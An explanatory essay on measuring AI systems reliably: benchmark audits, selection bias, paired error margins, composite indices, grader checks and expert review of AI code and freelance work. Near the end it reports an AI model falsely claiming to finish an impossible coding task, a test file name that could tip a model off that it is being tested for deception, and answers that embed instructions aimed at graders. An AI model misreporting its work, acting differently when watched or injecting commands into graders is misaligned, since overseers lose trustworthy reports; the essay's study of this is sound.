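In SWE-Bench Pro, the programming benchmark that OpenAI had recommended, models add features to real software projects and hidden tests check the results. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI published an audit of those tasks and withdrew its recommendation.

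In the audit described in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents investigated these by running the tests and reading the code, and a researcher then made the final decision, judging 200 tasks (27.4%) to be broken. Five engineers separately reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 (34.1%) to be broken. OpenAI's estimate of about 30% lies between the two. The other 445 tasks did not get the same review, so they may contain more faults.

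In *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent auditor checked the whole set and estimated that 15% to 24% of tasks were unsolvable. The unsolvable category is narrower because it excludes tasks whose tests are too lenient. If 24% of tasks were unsolvable, an honest solver could pass at most 76%, yet the best model passed 80.3%. Either some models had seen the solutions or guessed the hidden requirements, or the auditor was too strict.

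The four main types of fault all have counterparts in open-ended benchmarks:

| Fault in SWE-Bench Pro | Counterpart in a legal benchmark |
|---|---|
| The tests demand details that the prompt never mentions | The rubric gives points only for the reference answer's line of reasoning |
| The prompt leaves out requirements that the tests check | The question doesn't say which country's law applies |
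| The tests check too little, so incomplete work passes | The rubric has no criterion for a fatal error |
| The prompt points towards the wrong result | The question describes the contract in a way that contradicts its text |

These faults are much harder to find without tests or an answer key. An engineer can run a working solution and see which test fails and why. A low mark on a legal benchmark could mean that the answer is weak, the rubric is too narrow, the grader was careless or experts disagree. To find out which, an expert has to read the answer, the rubric and the grader's explanation. If that takes an hour per item, five experts who each review 286 items will spend 1,430 hours in total, and they may still disagree about whether the rubric is at fault. Even though the engineers could run the code, their judgements about the type of fault overlapped with the agents' in only 74% of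 cases.

The builder can look for faults with less effort while writing the items. A second expert can answer each question without seeing the rubric, and the grader can mark that answer along with the others. If the expert's answer scores badly, the builder should review the item before using it.

Repaired questions also need checking. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026) describes an experiment in which a language model rewrote faulty questions and an automatic checker found new flaws in 56% to 68% of the revised versions.

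### Keeping only the questions that models fail

Builders often test draft items on a current model and discard those it gets right. This makes a benchmark harder, but it also raises the share of faulty items. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 draft items have a wrong answer key or an unfair rubric, and that the model passes 90% of the sound items and none of the faulty ones. The filter keeps 95 sound items and all 50 faulty ones, so the faulty share rises from 5% to 34%.

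The filter also puts the model used for filtering at a disadvantage. Suppose systems A and B each fail 10% of the items, and their failures are unrelated. If the builder keeps only the items that A failed, A starts with a score of zero, while B passes about 90%. Running A again helps if its failures were bad luck, but not if it always fails those items.

In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested adversarial filters with 18 language models on four datasets. On one dataset, most models scored 80% to 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after a filter based on the strongest model. The ranking of the models changed with the choice of filter, and models did much worse when the filter used the same underlying model as they did. The filters also disproportionately kept items on which human annotators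 had disagreed. On a benchmark of contested questions, the ranking could therefore depend mostly on the items whose marks are least certain.

These models are now old, but the bias comes from the selection method and would affect newer models too. The bias can also be impossible to undo. TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, used a version of GPT-3 to filter some of its questions. *Benchmark Inflation* excluded those questions from its comparison partly because that version is no longer available, so nobody could filter new questions in the same way.

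A builder who needs difficult items can use several systems from different companies to select them, then leave those systems out of the ranking or test them on new items. An expert should check every item that all the systems fail. Keeping some easier items also helps distinguish the weaker systems from one another.

### Is 62% better than 58%?

Suppose system A passes 62% of 200 questions and system B passes 58%. The standard error of a pass rate p on n questions is √(p(1 − p)/n), or 3.4 points for A and 3.5 for B. If the two systems had answered different questions, the standard error of the gap would be √(3.4² + 3.5²) = 4.9 points. The 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or about ±10 points, so the 4-point gap is only weak evidence that A is better.

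But both systems answered the same questions, so they can be compared question by question, as Miller (2024) recommends in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. This removes most of the random variation due to question difficulty, since a hard question tends to lower both systems' scores. Suppose the systems get different results on 30 of the 200 questions, or 15%. A passed 8 more questions than B overall, so A must have passed 19 that B failed, and B must have passed 11 that A failed. If we count each question as +1 if only A passes, −1 if only B passes and 0 otherwise, the variance is 0.15 − 0.04² = 0.148. The standard error is √(0.148/200), or 2.7 points, and the margin is about ±5 points.

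The gap is still within the margin of error. If the systems were equally good, each of the 30 questions would be like a coin toss, and 30 tosses split 19 to 11 or more unevenly about 20% of the time.

The number of items needed to detect a real gap 80% of the time is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance / gap²

where 1.96 sets the 5% risk of a false alarm and 0.84 the 80% chance of success.

| | Treated as separate samples | Compared question by question |
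|---|---|---|
| 95% margin with 200 items | ±9.6 points | ±5.3 points |
| Items needed for a margin of ±4 points | 1,150 | 360 |
| Items needed to detect a 4-point gap 80% of the time | 2,350 | 730 |

How much the paired method helps depends on how often the systems disagree. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many thousands of pairs of models and found that, as a rule of thumb, the standard error of a paired gap is about the same as that of one model's score. Here that would give a margin of about ±7 points, equivalent to the systems disagreeing on 24% of the items. The builder would then need nearly 1,200 items instead of 730.

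Rubric scores work the same way. The builder subtracts B's mark from A's on each item, then divides the standard deviation of these differences by the square root of the number of items. The margin is about twice the result. If marks are out of 10 and the differences have a standard deviation of 2 points, the margin on 200 items is ±0.28 points.

These formulas assume independent items, so they give too small a margin if several questions concern the same contract or reword one another. Miller found that the correct standard error on a reading test with many questions per passage was three times the one calculated by assuming independence. If the 200 questions came from 40 contracts, five from each, and the differences within a contract had a correlation of 0.3, the margin of ±5.3 points would grow by a factor of √(1 + 4 × 0.3) to ±7.9.

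Few open-ended benchmarks have 730 questions. ResearchRubrics required 28 hours per question, and at that rate writing 730 would take more than 20,000 hours. Researchers can still use small tests to learn what systems get wrong, but a single question can change the rankings. In the study by Ismail and colleagues, which had five clinical cases, GPT 5.4 averaged 0.38 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.37. Without the case about a ruptured aorta, Gemini would have led by 0.36 to 0.34. The researchers say that five cases can't support conclusions about rankings.

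### Adding runs and graders to the margin

Some of the variation in the last example comes from the systems giving different answers each time. If each system answers every question K times and G graders mark all the answers, then

variance of the gap = (item variance + run variance / K) / n + grader variance / G

Item variance is how much the true gap between the systems differs from question to question. Run variance covers changes from one answer to the next to the same question, including random grading errors. Grader variance is how much the overall gap depends on who grades the answers.

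Suppose that run variance makes up 0.10 of the 0.148 total variance in the example. With four runs per question, the margin falls from ±5.3 to ±3.8 points, just below the 4-point gap. Even unlimited runs couldn't bring it below ±3.0, because the test still has only 200 questions. In Wang's comparisons, run variance was usually larger than item variance, so repeating questions often helped. Those tests all had answer keys, so it is unclear how far this holds for judged answers.

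Repeated runs can't replace varied questions, however. If a builder runs the same 200 questions ten times and reports only the spread of the ten scores, that spread doesn't show how much the scores would vary with a different set of questions. Miller also advises against making a model's output less random just to reduce noise, since this can change its average score.

Differences between graders add error that more questions can't reduce. If the gap between A and B varies from grader to grader with a standard deviation of 3 points, using a single grader raises the margin of error from ±5.3 to ±7.9 points. Using four graders lowers it to ±6.1. With one grader, the margin would still be ±5.9 even if the test had a million questions.

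Comparing many systems on a leaderboard also makes it more likely that some differences will look significant by chance. Ten systems make 45 pairs, and if all ten were equally good, a 5% threshold would still produce about two "significant" differences on average. *evalci* (2026) offers a free program that runs paired tests on a table of results for each item, and suggests applying it to public leaderboards to see how many differences in rank are noise. This requires builders to publish the results for each item.

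### Combining tests into one index

An index needs weights, such as the 60% that the Conceptual Reasoning Index gives to judging arguments, and the weights can decide who wins. Miller's paper includes invented results for two models called Galleon and Dreadnought:

| | Questions | Galleon | Dreadnought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 5,000 | 65.5% | 63.0% |
| Programming | 164 | 83.6% | 86.7% |
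| School mathematics in several languages | 2,500 | 75.3% | 78.0% |
| Average with equal weights | | 74.8% | 75.9% |
| Average over all the questions | | 69.1% | 68.4% |

Dreadnought wins if each test counts equally, but Galleon wins if each question counts equally, because most of the questions are competition mathematics. If the other two tests share the remaining weight equally, Galleon leads whenever competition mathematics has more than about 54% of the total weight.

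The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) estimates its weights from the data. It combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and uses the formula from item response theory with whole benchmarks in place of single items:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α its slope. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. Models don't all have to be run on the same benchmarks, because models run on several benchmarks link them.

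Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty. As a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, but from 39% to 59% on WeirdML. ARC-AGI therefore separates models in that range better, but it stops being useful sooner as models improve. Scores near 0% or 100% are weak evidence of a model's capability, so the index includes only models with at least four scores between 10% and 90%. It reports a 90% interval with each model's ECI score.

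A single scale works because benchmark scores tend to rise together. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations*, the average rank correlation among 15 benchmarks was 0.73. The reason is unclear, but Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) suggests that models may have a general ability, like IQ in people, or that companies may work on every subject before each release.

Epoch AI warns that a specialised model may get a low ECI even if it is very capable in its own field. Its *Domain-specific ECI* recalculates the index using only the benchmarks from one field, so a model with a general ECI of 155 might, for example, have 160 for mathematics. The data can show which benchmarks separate models well, but not which abilities a user needs.

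Weighting tasks by how often they occur, as Artificial Analysis does, comes closer to answering that question, but it doesn't account for how serious a mistake would be. A lawyer may draft a hundred routine letters for every urgent injunction, and a mistake in the injunction can harm the client far more. The builder can ask several users for their weights and calculate the ranking with each set. If the top-ranked system changes, the separate scores are more useful than the index.

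## Checking the test against known quality and real outcomes

A test can have varied questions, careful graders and narrow margins of error and still rank worse answers above better ones. Before trusting it, the builder can check whether it correctly ranks answers whose relative quality is already known, then compare its scores with real outcomes outside the test.

### Answers with a known order

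The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* compared answers that a model had written at three quality levels. A builder learns more from pairs that differ in one known way, because a wrong ordering then points to its cause. The table shows five kinds of pair, with 40 pairs of each kind. The descriptions fit the question about the Tillman clause, and the results are invented:

| Kind of pair | The two answers | Right result | Pairs ordered correctly |
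|---|---|---|---|
| One planted error | A sound answer, and a copy saying that a court can rewrite the clause instead of only deleting words | The original scores higher | 31 of 40 |
| Padding | A sound answer, and a copy with a page of irrelevant contract law | The copy doesn't score higher | 36 of 40 |
| Confident nonsense | A plain, sound answer, and a polished one that relies on an invented case | The plain answer scores higher | 38 of 40 |
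| Unusual but sound | A well-argued answer by a route the rubric doesn't list, and a conventional one with a serious mistake | The unusual answer scores higher | 18 of 40 |
| Novice and expert | Answers by a first-year student and an employment lawyer | The lawyer's answer scores higher | 34 of 40 |

The test orders 157 of the 200 pairs correctly (78.5%), but it does no better than chance on unusual answers, which the builder would have missed by looking only at the total. The test therefore probably rewards conformity to the rubric.

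A second expert should confirm the intended order of each pair without knowing which answer is which, because an edit meant to spoil an answer sometimes does no harm. The pairs should then go into an ordinary batch of answers so that human graders don't start looking for traps. Nagl describes a similar practice in high-stakes exams, where hidden scripts with known scores show when an examiner has become harsher or more lenient. He also suggests attacking a grader with answers that copy out the facts of the case and answers that contain instructions to the grader.

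Pairs of novice and expert work are the least certain, because an expert may skip steps that a student spells out. Work that experts once approved may also fail a second review. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four software maintainers, who decide which changes enter a project's code, reviewed 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers didn't know where the changes came from, and they accepted only 68%. They rated the average change as 90% of the way to being acceptable, so they were probably disagreeing about finishing touches. The right target for a test is therefore the rate that experts reach on the same pairs, which may be well below 100%.

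### What rate should disqualify a test

A test should at least beat guessing. When one answer in each pair has to win, a coin toss orders 27 or more of 40 pairs correctly only about 2% of the time. If a test orders fewer than 27 of 40 correctly for any such kind of pair, the builder has no good evidence that it beats guessing on that kind, and shouldn't use it until the fault is fixed.

The experts' rate sets a higher bar. Suppose that experts order 38 of the 40 planted-error pairs correctly and the test orders 31. The 95% confidence interval for the test's true rate runs from about 62% to 88%, entirely below the experts' 95%. Whether that matters depends on the test's purpose. If it misses different errors on each run, the misses tend to average out over hundreds of answers, and it may still rank systems well. If it misses the same nine errors every time, a system that often makes that kind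 of mistake will score too high however many questions the builder adds. Grading the nine pairs several more times shows whether the misses repeat.

A test that certifies systems as fit to advise clients has to meet a stricter standard. Even a test that catches confident nonsense in 38 of 40 pairs could still miss one such answer in six over the long run. Ruling that out takes a few hundred pairs of that kind.

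### A review of 445 benchmarks

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) checked how benchmark builders deal with validity ("construct validity" in the paper). They searched the proceedings of six leading conferences from 2018 to 2024, and 29 experts reviewed the 445 language-model benchmarks that met their criteria.

| What the benchmark's paper did | Share of benchmarks |
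|---|---|
| Defined the ability it set out to measure | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| Compared results with similar benchmarks | 35.2% |
| Compared results with human performance | 32.4% |
| Compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Reported uncertainty or a statistical test | 16.0% |

Almost half of the definitions concerned contested ideas, such as harmlessness, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. These percentages are approximate because the reviewers' judgements varied. On 46 papers that two people reviewed, agreement corrected for chance averaged 0.524. The review also left out benchmarks that companies had released without publishing at a conference. And 81.3% of the benchmarks used exact matching for at least part of their grading, so the review shows more about tests with answer keys than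 about judged ones.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations:

1. Define the ability, and say what the definition leaves out.
2. Keep unrelated skills from affecting the score.
3. Choose tasks that represent the whole field.
4. Explain the weaknesses of any reused data.
5. Prepare for questions leaking into training data.
6. Use statistics to compare models.
7. Analyse the errors that models make.
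8. Justify the claim that the test measures the ability.

They don't expect every benchmark to follow all eight, but they ask builders to publish the checklist with a reason for each item they skipped.

Their example for the third recommendation is AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problem writers choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score is a poor guide to how it would handle larger numbers. A legal benchmark would have a similar flaw if every fact in its exam cases mattered, because real clients also mention many irrelevant facts.

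Error analysis is especially useful for judged answers. The builder reads a sample of low-scoring answers and checks whether each one failed because the model lacked the ability being tested. If 20 of 50 low marks on a test of legal strategy come from answers that ran over a word limit, the test is partly measuring how well models follow instructions. Bean and colleagues suggest testing such skills separately and letting models retry when only the format was wrong.

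### How the format changes the result

A study's conclusion can depend on its question format. In *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis* (2023), the law professors Jonathan Choi and Daniel Schwarcz had students take law exams with and without help from GPT-4. With its help, students scored 29 percentile points higher on multiple-choice questions but no higher on essays.

GPT-4 is long out of date, so the result doesn't show how much current models would help. It also has more than one possible explanation. Multiple-choice questions may depend more on recalling rules, which the model could supply, while essays also require students to spot issues and apply rules to facts. Alternatively, the essay marks may have been too noisy to show a modest gain. A benchmark meant to support conclusions about memo writing has to include memos, and its builder can check whether a format that is easier to grade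 ranks the systems in the same order.

### Would a client accept the work?

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 240 finished freelance projects, including architectural plans, animations and data analyses, along with their original briefs and files. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent gets the same brief and files, and three evaluators compare its work with the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which a majority judges the agent's work at least as good as the professional's and acceptable to a reasonable client.

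Mazeika and colleagues first tried a rubric for each project, but found that work could meet every criterion and still fall short of professional standards, particularly in design. They instead asked evaluators for an overall judgement with a written reason, which took 11.4 minutes on average.

The 94.4% agreement they report between evaluators is weaker evidence than it looks, because nearly all the work was bad. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 3% of projects would agree 94% of the time. Comparisons of two agents' work are more convincing. Evaluators could choose either agent's work or call the two equal, and they agreed 56.9% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. They preferred opposite agents only 5.9% of the time.

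The best agent in October 2025, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six projects. Those six were worth $1,720 of the $143,991 total, or 1.2%, so Manus succeeded on cheaper projects than average. Less than a year later, Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

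With 240 projects, the 95% margin of error on the 41.3% result is about six points, so chance can't explain the rise. Better test conditions may explain part of it. By the time of the Fable 5 result, agents had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised their work until it approved the work or the budget ran out. The Center for AI Safety found that this criticism improved the work but didn't publish results without it for comparison.

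The index is closer to a real outcome than an exam question, but its evaluators only imagine how a client would react. No real client pays for the agent's work or finds out a month later that a floor plan was wrong. The index also excludes projects that require teamwork or conversations with the client, so even a score of 100% wouldn't show that an agent could replace a freelancer.

The Remote Labor Index can be used to test ideas from other benchmarks. METR's time horizons are based on the assumption that AI systems fail more often on tasks that take people longer. On the Remote Labor Index, success rates didn't fall as projects took people longer. Models could finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, yet they failed at transcribing music, which a skilled professional does quickly. A time horizon measured on software tasks is therefore a poor predictor of success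 on freelance work in general.

### A grader that worked on last year's systems

The Center for AI Safety also built a model grader to replace the human evaluators. It opened both pieces of work and decided whether a client would accept the agent's. The team adjusted its strictness until it accepted about 3% of the work by four older systems, as the human evaluators had. It then graded two newer ones:

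| System | Human evaluators | Model grader |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The grader still ranked the systems almost correctly, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but it accepted two to three times as much of the newer work as people did. One project by GPT-5.5 suggests why. The client wanted realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom, based on a 3D model. GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. A grader would notice this only by opening and inspecting the model, and the Center for AI Safety argues that AI graders are weak at this kind of software use.

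A set of known-quality pairs can also go out of date. If the flawed answers all come from last year's systems, the test may catch every one but miss the less obvious mistakes that this year's systems make. The builder should add new pairs whenever a much stronger system appears.

### Code that passes its tests but fails review

In programming, researchers can compare an automatic score with an expert's decision about the same work. In *Research Update* (2025), METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two large software projects. Its code passed the original programmers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 submissions and judged that none was ready to use. Four of the 15 had passed all the original tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. The reviewers estimated that fixing these four would take an average of 26 minutes each,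 compared with 1.3 hours for a person to do a typical task from scratch.

That study was small, and the reviewers didn't maintain the projects. In METR's 2026 study, maintainers reviewed 296 code changes that five AI models had written for SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI has since abandoned. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change. They would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the benchmark's tests, even after METR adjusted for how often they rejected good human work.

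METR made that allowance by dividing each model's acceptance rate by the 68% acceptance rate for human changes. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted score is 34 / 68, or 50%. On this scale, the automatic scores averaged 24 points higher than the maintainers' scores. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

The adjustment is sensible, but it rests on only 47 human changes, and METR's error bars don't include the uncertainty in the 68%, which is about 13 points either way at 95% confidence. The same model's adjusted score would be 62% if the true rate were 55%, and 42% if it were 81%. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human changes, which would have raised the baseline. These problems don't remove the gap, which appeared in all three projects.

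The reviewers rejected some changes because they didn't fix the problem or broke something else, which the tests should have caught. They rejected others that worked but were verbose or ignored the project's style, which the tests didn't measure. More tests could help catch the first kind of fault, but judging the second requires reading the code.

METR's study establishes that a score of 60% on such a benchmark doesn't mean that a project could use 60% of the code. METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. They had one attempt and no feedback, while human programmers usually revise their work after a review. The models are also old now. The evidence that the gap was widening was weak, and it disappeared when METR included only the models that were the best when they were released.

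### When a good answer has a bad result

Outcomes can also mislead. In the Tillman case, two of the three courts accepted the employee's argument that "interested" covered shareholdings, but she won in only one. Anyone who graded the argument by the final result would have marked it wrong, even though the Supreme Court agreed with it.

A good brief can lose a weak case, and the best lawyers or systems may get more of the weak ones. Suppose a law firm gives its hardest cases to system A and its easiest to system B:

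| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Weak cases won | 24 of 80 (30%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Strong cases won | 18 of 20 (90%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |
| All cases won | 42 of 100 (42%) | 68 of 100 (68%) |

A does better on both kinds of case, but B has a much better overall record. Assigning cases at random would make the comparison fair. If the firm won't do that, an expert can rate the strength of each case before seeing the brief, and the builder can compare results among cases of similar strength.

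Even a fair comparison may need more cases than anyone has. If better briefs raise the chance of winning from 50% to 55%, the builder needs about 1,560 cases per system to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The builder needs fewer cases when the outcome depends much more on the writing than a court's judgment does, such as whether a partner sends a memo without changes or how many minutes someone spends correcting it.

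For some work, checking a test against real outcomes is unsafe. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* points out that the most direct way to learn whether an AI system is safe would be to let it act and see what happens. Safer tests provide less direct evidence, so researchers have to judge how well a good test result predicts behaviour in real use.

### Answers that graders can't fully check

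As AI systems improve, some of their answers will look impressive but be hard to check. First Proof, a test of ten research-level mathematics problems, shows how much work checking can be. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, reports that the organisers paid experts to spend two days together reviewing proofs by AI systems. Reviewing a typical proof for a journal takes half a year or more. The graders accepted a proof if its flaws were minor and easy to repair, but some proofs were so close to that line that the best system's score was "six or seven" out of ten. Those June 2026 scores are out of date, but such work is still difficult to grade, and most legal and philosophical arguments are less precise than a proof.

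Bowkis and colleagues argue that the errors left after review are harder to find, on average, than the errors that were there before it. Suppose a batch of answers contains 80 errors that reviewers catch 90% of the time and 20 that they catch 10% of the time. After review, 8 of the first kind and 18 of the second remain. The hard-to-find errors have gone from 20% of the total to 69%. Training a system on the reviewers' approval can have the same effect, because it discourages only the errors that they notice.

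AI systems may also make mistakes that reviewers don't think to look for because no human would make them. In the paper's example, an AI system doing research writes a test of whether another model is deceptive and names the file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to the model that it is being tested. AI systems can also produce more work than people have time to read, and some of their arguments may use concepts that reviewers can't follow.

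Errors can also be correlated. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new AI system is safe but share one assumption about how such systems behave. If each paper independently had a 10% chance of being wrong, all ten would almost never be wrong together. But if the shared assumption has a 10% chance of being false, there is a 10% chance that all ten could be wrong at once. Graders on a panel can likewise all make the same mistake if they share a blind spot.

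The paper presents an argument without experiments of its own, though it cites evidence that current models misreport their work. For instance, GPT-5.5 falsely said it had completed an impossible coding task in 29% of samples. Bowkis and colleagues accept that people can still catch many such errors fairly easily, so their claim about undetectable errors is a forecast.

In reply to a summary that Bowkis and colleagues posted on the online forum LessWrong, one reader expected people to discount AI-written research rather than be fooled by it. Millions of AI papers might then change minds only as much as thousands of human ones would, which would waste effort but cause less overconfidence. This is plausible for readers who know they can't check the work. Such discounting is less helpful for a benchmark, because marking every system down equally doesn't reveal which one makes more hidden errors.

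Another reader, who works on testing physical AI systems, thought part of the problem was easier than the paper suggests, because engineers can list the situations that matter, measure how many a test has covered, and check whether the system behaved acceptably in each. The reader conceded that this doesn't solve the problem of correlated evidence. A third reply made that problem look worse with the example of banks before 2008, which priced bundles of mortgages using models whose data came from years when house prices had only risen. Checking the calculations more carefully wouldn't have helped, because they all relied on the same data. This is a reason to have someone from outside the panel's school of thought review a benchmark's questions as well as its marks.

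Carlsmith had been more hopeful in 2025. He expected that automating experimental research, which people are better at evaluating, would help them test and improve the automation of conceptual work.

### Whether critiques and debate help graders

A model can help graders by pointing out possible flaws. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues planted errors in code and found that a model trained to write critiques caught more of them than paid human reviewers did. The model also flagged problems that didn't exist. People working with it flagged fewer of these than the model alone and caught about as many real errors.

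Another way is a debate, in which two models defend opposing answers and a less informed judge chooses between them. Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). The debaters had read a story that the judges hadn't. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one. For model judges, the figures were 76% and 48%.

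Both experiments used older models and questions with known answers, and the debaters could quote passages from the story to settle a point. A dispute about which legal principle should prevail may have no passage that settles it. Bowkis and colleagues also say that splitting a hard judgement into smaller ones still leaves some that experts dispute, and that existing methods don't show how to recombine judgements whose errors are correlated. They think splitting is still useful if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often they are in the research they have in mind.

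They suggest testing such methods on questions that experts can judge and non-experts can't. A legal benchmark could ask trainee lawyers to pick the better answer in each of 40 pairs that senior lawyers have already judged, with critiques provided for a random half of the pairs. Some of the critiques should make false criticisms of sound answers. If the critiques help trainees find planted errors but also make them reject more sound answers, they may only be making the trainees harsher.
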